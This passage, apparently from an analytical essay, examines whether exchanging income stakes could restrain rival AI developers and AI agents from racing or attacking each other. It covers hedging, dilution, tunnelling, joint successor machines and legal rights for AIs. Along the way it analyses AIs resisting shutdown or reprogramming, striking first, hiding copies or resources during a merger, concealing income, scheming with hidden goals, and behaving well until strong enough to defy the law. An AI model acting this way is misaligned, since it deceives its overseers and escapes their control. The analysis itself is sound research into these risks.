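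The model is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the 75% risk and the 18 months come from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would match that speed. But it helps to show why a stake, which would reduce what a company gains by going faster, differs from a safety audit. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

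Better safety research alone may not end a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can each pause, race or choose any speed in between. If the danger is low enough, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown. Faster progress on safety makes a slowdown easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

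Secrecy about capabilities may make a race safer or more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But Gan describes work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back. The results may differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once, while firms that act over time need to see whether a rival is keeping to an agreed slowdown.

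All these models also assume that the winner pays what it owes. A stake in a rival that wins everything is worth little if the winner can refuse to honour it.

### Investors in more than one AI developer

Some leading AI developers already have owners in common, and at least one has owned part of another. Court filings reported in March 2025 showed that Google held about 14% of its competitor Anthropic, with no votes or board seats. If Google acted fully on that stake, its λ towards Anthropic would be 0.14, while Anthropic's towards Google would be zero. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia, already an investor in OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Later funding rounds may have changed these holdings.

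No study appears to have shown that such investments changed how fast or how carefully any developer works. This would be hard to test because ownership data are less accessible for private companies than for public ones, as Ederer and Tecu point out. The closest evidence is from venture capital, where funds with stakes in competing start-ups held back those that were behind. That might reduce the number of competitors in a race without slowing the leader.

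Some of these investors also sell computing power to the developers they invest in, which gives them a reason to prefer a faster race. Suppose an investor owns 10% of each side in the lottery contest for a prize of 120, and makes 50 cents of profit on every dollar the sides spend. Without an exchange of stakes, the sides spend 60 in total, and the investor earns 30 from sales and 6 from its shares. After a quarter exchange, they spend 40, and the investor earns 20 from sales and 8 from its shares. The exchange would lower the investor's total from 36 to 28, even though it owns part of both sides.

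## What keeps a stake in force?

A stake in a rival restrains an agent only while the agent gains when the rival earns more. The agent can end this incentive by selling the stake or betting against it. The rival can end it by keeping income where the stake doesn't cover it, and a war can cancel both sides' stakes at once.

### Selling the claim

In the quantity game, two firms that have exchanged quarter stakes earn 1,728 each. Suppose each may then sell its stake in the other to an outsider, who foresees how outputs will change and pays a fair price. If only one firm sells, its λ falls to 0 and it raises its output from 36 to 45. Its rival, which sees the sale and still holds a stake in the seller, cuts its output to 30. The payoffs below include the sale price.

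| Choices | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both keep their claims | 1,728 and 1,728 |
| One sells | 1,856 for the seller, 1,519 for the other |
| Both sell | 1,600 and 1,600 |

Each firm does better by selling its claim, whatever the other does, so the exchange creates a new prisoner's dilemma. The contract could prevent this by banning sales, or by cancelling both claims as soon as either firm sells.

Under price competition, the firms may not need such a rule. In the earlier example with differentiated products (k = 1), a firm that sold its claim would end up with 1,657 instead of 1,687.5, because it would lower its price and its rival would respond by doing the same.

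### Hedging the claim

An agent that can't sell its stake in a rival can cancel the stake's effect by hedging, which means placing a bet that pays off when the stake loses value. After a quarter exchange, for instance, a bank might agree to pay the agent 25 cents for every dollar the rival's income falls, and to collect 25 cents from the agent for every dollar it rises.

*The New Vote Buying* (Hu and Black, 2006) describes "empty voting", in which investors hold more votes than economic interest, for example by hedging their shares. In late 2004, the drug company Mylan agreed to buy a competitor, King, at a high price, and Mylan's shares fell sharply. The hedge fund Perry owned 7 million King shares and wanted the deal to go through. It bought 9.9% of Mylan, becoming the largest shareholder, and hedged the whole position. Perry could then vote on the deal as a Mylan shareholder, but because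 of its King shares, it stood to gain more the more Mylan overpaid.

An investor can also borrow shares long enough to vote them. In 2002 the fund Laxey Partners owned about 1% of British Land, a property company, but cast more than 9% of the votes at its annual meeting. It had borrowed almost 42 million shares just before the date that determined who could vote.

An investor can also have a stake in a company's profit without appearing on its list of shareholders. Perry acquired the economic equivalent of 16% of a New Zealand company, Rubicon, through contracts with banks, and didn't disclose it, although holders of 5% normally had to. When a shareholder vote approached, Perry ended the contracts and took over the shares that the banks had bought to cover themselves. A list of shareholders can therefore overstate or understate how much an investor cares about a company's profit.

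Much of the market evidence on common ownership relies on the holdings that American institutions report. When Hu and Black wrote, those reports left out both hedges and stakes held through private contracts, which further weakens the evidence. The error is probably small for index funds, which have little reason to bet against their own portfolios.

Company insiders also hedge, usually to reduce their risk and postpone taxes while keeping their votes. This can raise λ. If a controlling shareholder owns 40% of one firm and 10% of its rival, λ is 1/4. Hedging three quarters of the 40% stake leaves the shareholder with a 10% exposure to each firm, which raises λ to 1.

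AI agents could write a ban on hedging into their contract, but each would then need to see the other's dealings with everyone else.

### Dilution

A firm that issues new shares dilutes the claims of its existing shareholders, including any rival that holds a stake. Suppose a firm is worth 100 and has 100 shares, of which a rival owns 25. The firm issues another 100 shares to its controlling shareholder at a tenth of the current share value. The firm is now worth 110, and the rival's 25 shares are worth 13.75 instead of 25.

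If the controlling shareholder had paid the full price, the competitor's shares would still be worth 25, but the competitor's claim on each future dollar of profit would have dropped from 25 cents to 12.5 cents, halving its λ. Dilution can therefore weaken a stake's effect on behaviour without reducing the stake's value.

Atanasov, Black and colleagues (2006), in *How Does Law Affect Finance?*, studied the effects of Bulgaria's 2002 change to its securities law. Small shareholders had suffered severe dilution before the change, but took part equally in new share issues afterwards. Returns on assets then fell at the firms where the risk of dilution had been highest, which suggests some controlling shareholders switched to taking money out of their firms directly.

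Under reward exchange, an agent promises a fixed fraction of its income, so issuing shares can't dilute the stake, but copying the agent can. If an agent makes three copies of itself and divides its work equally among the four, a claim on a quarter of the original's earnings covers only a sixteenth of what the group earns.

This would suit a paperclip AI better than a self-interested agent, because a paperclip AI doesn't care which copy holds the matter. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib) makes a similar point about trust. An AI could safely share control of its money with an exact copy if it wants all its copies to help their users, but not if it wants to be the helper itself, because each copy would then try to take the money for its own efforts.

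### Diverting income

Self-interested agents can still move income to an unlisted account. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) defines its title term as the transfer of assets and profits out of a firm for the benefit of those who control it. *Law and Tunneling* (Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello, 2011) explains that insiders can take a firm's current income, trade assets with it at unfair prices, or acquire its shares too cheaply.

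Stakes increase an agent's incentive to divert income. An agent that has exchanged a quarter of its income keeps 75 cents of each dollar it reports and all of each dollar it hides, so it gains by hiding income whenever this costs less than 25 cents per dollar. If it had exchanged half, it would gain whenever hiding costs less than 50 cents per dollar.

If one agent hides everything it earns, its own λ falls only from 1/3 to 1/4, because it still receives a quarter of the other's income. The other agent's λ falls to 0. Hiding income therefore mainly removes the victim's reason for restraint, once the victim finds out.

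Cross-shareholding can worsen the problem if the shares carry votes and one person controls both firms. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, consider a controller who directly owns a fraction s of each of two companies, which own a fraction h of each other. The controller commands s + h of the votes in each company but receives only

s/(1 − h)

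of the profits. With s at 5.6% and h at 44.4%, the controller has half the votes and a tenth of the profits. Suitable choices of s and h can make that share of profits as small as the controller likes without loosening control.

A controller's decisions become more distorted as their share of the profits shrinks. Suppose a project would bring the controller private benefits equal to 3% of the project's value. A controller who receives half the profits would reject an alternative without such benefits even if it were worth up to 3% more, while one who receives a tenth would reject an alternative worth up to 27% more.

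Bebchuk and colleagues note that outside shareholders have less protection than creditors, who get paid first and can write restrictions into their loans. But two rivals couldn't protect their stakes by turning them into loans. A lender receives the same amount however well the borrower does, as long as the borrower can pay, so its λ would usually be 0. Another remedy would make controllers keep a larger share of the profits. Bebchuk and Kastiel's *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* examines ways to require a minimum share.

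### When one side can take everything

Suppose two agents each hold one unit of resources. Either can attack, which lowers its payoff by c. The attacker wins everything with probability p and otherwise loses everything. An attack is therefore worth 2p − c, and peace is worth 1.

After the agents exchange quarter stakes, peace is still worth 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 to each. If war cancels all claims, an attack is still worth 2p − c, so neither this nor any other equal exchange deters it. An agent that has a 70% chance of winning and loses 0.25 by fighting expects 1.15 from attacking, with or without stakes.

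If the claims survive the war, the winner owes the loser a quarter of its two units. The same attack is then worth

0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.95,

so the agent would rather keep the peace. But someone has to make the winner pay, and anyone able to do that could probably also make it return what it took. In a patent race or a lawsuit a court can enforce the claim, which is why stakes could reduce spending there.

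An exchange of stakes can deter an attack slightly if it makes peace more profitable. In the quantity game, a firm that eliminated its rival would earn the monopoly profit of 3,600. If an attempt cost nothing and failure left the firm with nothing, the attempt would be worthwhile at a 44% chance of success without stakes and at 48% after a quarter exchange.

A one-sided stake can do more. If the weaker agent gives the stronger one a claim on slightly more than 15% of its unit and gets nothing in return, peace becomes worth more to the stronger agent than the 1.15 it expects from attacking. The weaker agent still prefers peace, since it expects only 0.35 from attacking. The stake works here as a payment for peace, not through λ. These calculations leave out future dealings between the agents and changes in their relative strength.

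Suppose an agent could destroy its rival's unit rather than seize it, and gain g by doing so, perhaps by taking over the rival's customers. Without stakes, any gain above zero would be enough reason to do it. If the two had exchanged quarter stakes, the agent would lose its quarter of the destroyed unit and keep only three quarters of g, so it would hold back unless g were more than a third of the unit's value.

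Even this restraint disappears if the victim's claim on the attacker ends when the victim is destroyed. The attacker loses a quarter of the victim's unit but no longer has to pay out a quarter of its own. The victim's claim can deter the attack only if it passes to someone who can still collect.

Stakes can therefore discourage harm that lowers a rival's income but leaves the contract in force, such as a price war or minor sabotage. They can't discourage an agent from seizing everything its rival has, or from destroying the rival, unless somebody else can enforce the claims afterwards.

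### Building a joint successor

A full merger avoids this problem because it leaves no separate party to attack or withdraw. Tim Freeman suggested a procedure that would make such a merger possible, originally as a way for an AI to prove what program it runs. The AI agrees to let a new machine replace it, and another AI helps monitor the machine's construction. The old AI then shuts down and transfers all its resources to the new machine.

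Dai pointed out that two AIs could use the same procedure to build and check the joint successor he had proposed in 2008.

Either AI might cheat by keeping its resources after the other has transferred. Dai proposed programming the successor to carry out the joint plan only if both transfer. If just one does, the successor acts as that AI would have acted alone. In the coin game, a successor that receives both players' coins gives both up, and each player's side gets four. A successor that receives only one coin keeps it, so a player that holds back ends up with one coin instead of four.

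Dai intended this to replace courts, but not bargaining. Participants in the online discussion of the idea worked out that a joint machine could enforce any outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the coin game, one such outcome is a lottery that gives one player 4.75 coins on average and the other only 1. The founders still have to choose among these outcomes.

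The AIs also have to check what they have built, because one could hide a copy of itself or some of its resources before the handover, much as a controlling shareholder can divert income. One participant in the discussion objected that each AI would have to trust everyone with any allegiance to the other.

A more basic objection is that monitoring the construction shows the founders which program the successor runs, but not necessarily what it will do. If the program is a large neural network, anyone can read its numbers, but no one has much idea what they mean, as Arbel and colleagues put it. Dai replied that AIs might need only to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals, then optimise a successor for a weighted average of those parts' outputs. They would probably still have to understand those parts to agree on the weights. Dai also expected AIs with easily separable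 goals to outcompete the others, because they could merge.

Agents that exchange stakes have to keep checking each other's accounts, but after a successful merger there is nothing left to enforce.

### Letting AIs own property

Stakes also require agents that can own things and go to court. Under current law AIs can do neither, and they belong to the companies that make them. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. They argue that without these rights, people will want to shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from theirs, the AI will want to resist, and each side will do best to strike first.

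A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because no victim would be left to sue after a breach. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on many small trades, which courts can enforce and which make continued peace worth more than victory. These rights would give a stake a legal owner and a way to collect unpaid income, but they wouldn't change whether seizure is worthwhile unless the gains from trade were large enough.

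Salib and Goldstein accept that conflict could still happen in many ways. Their argument also depends on people having something worth selling to AIs. They expect people to have this for longer than many assume, because even an AI that is better at every task may gain most by spending its time on the most valuable work and paying people to do the rest.

A trusted third party could stand in for legal ownership. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers deals in which a foundation would hold assets for an AI that secretly pursues its own goals. Such a foundation could also strengthen an agreement between two AIs. Suppose each agent in the seizure example deposits a quarter of its unit with the foundation, and an attacker forfeits its deposit. An attack can then win at most 1.5 units, and the agent with a 70% chance of success expects only 0.8, less than it gets from peace.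 This works only if the attacker can't seize the foundation's assets.

Arbel and colleagues go further than basic rights and propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but AIs would run it. Its owners would have to be identifiable people, and changes of ownership would take effect only when publicly recorded.

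The AI in charge would hold a cryptographic key and could give other AIs limited, revocable permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. The law would treat any action taken with a valid credential as the A-corp's own, no matter which copy acted.

This would prevent some of the ways a stake can lapse. A claim on an A-corp's income would cover everything its AIs earned in its name, so an agent couldn't dilute the claim by dividing its work among copies inside the A-corp. The record of each action would help trace missing money, and a court could seize the A-corp's assets if it refused to pay. But public records of ownership wouldn't reveal a hedge, and an AI could still try to move business to a separate A-corp.

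The requirement for human owners seems to rule out direct cross-shareholding between A-corps, though two of them could contract to exchange income. It also means an A-corp's stake may not benefit the AI that runs it. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could take out all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp, although they think an owner might let a successful AI use some of the money for its own goals.

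Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar, argued in 2018 that the law should ban algorithms from running businesses, because such businesses would be useful mostly for crime and could move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could refuse unregistered AIs access to large markets and computing power. They concede that few AIs would register voluntarily and propose making registration compulsory for those that take economically significant actions.

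Another objection is that successful A-corps would gradually take over much of the economy and leave people with little influence. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that people would still have the vote.

Critics also worry that an AI might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to stop obeying the law. Arbel and colleagues argue that owning property legally would make rebellion less attractive, that courts could confiscate a dangerous A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would help defend a system they profited from. But confiscation deters an A-corp only while the state and its allies are strong enough to enforce it.
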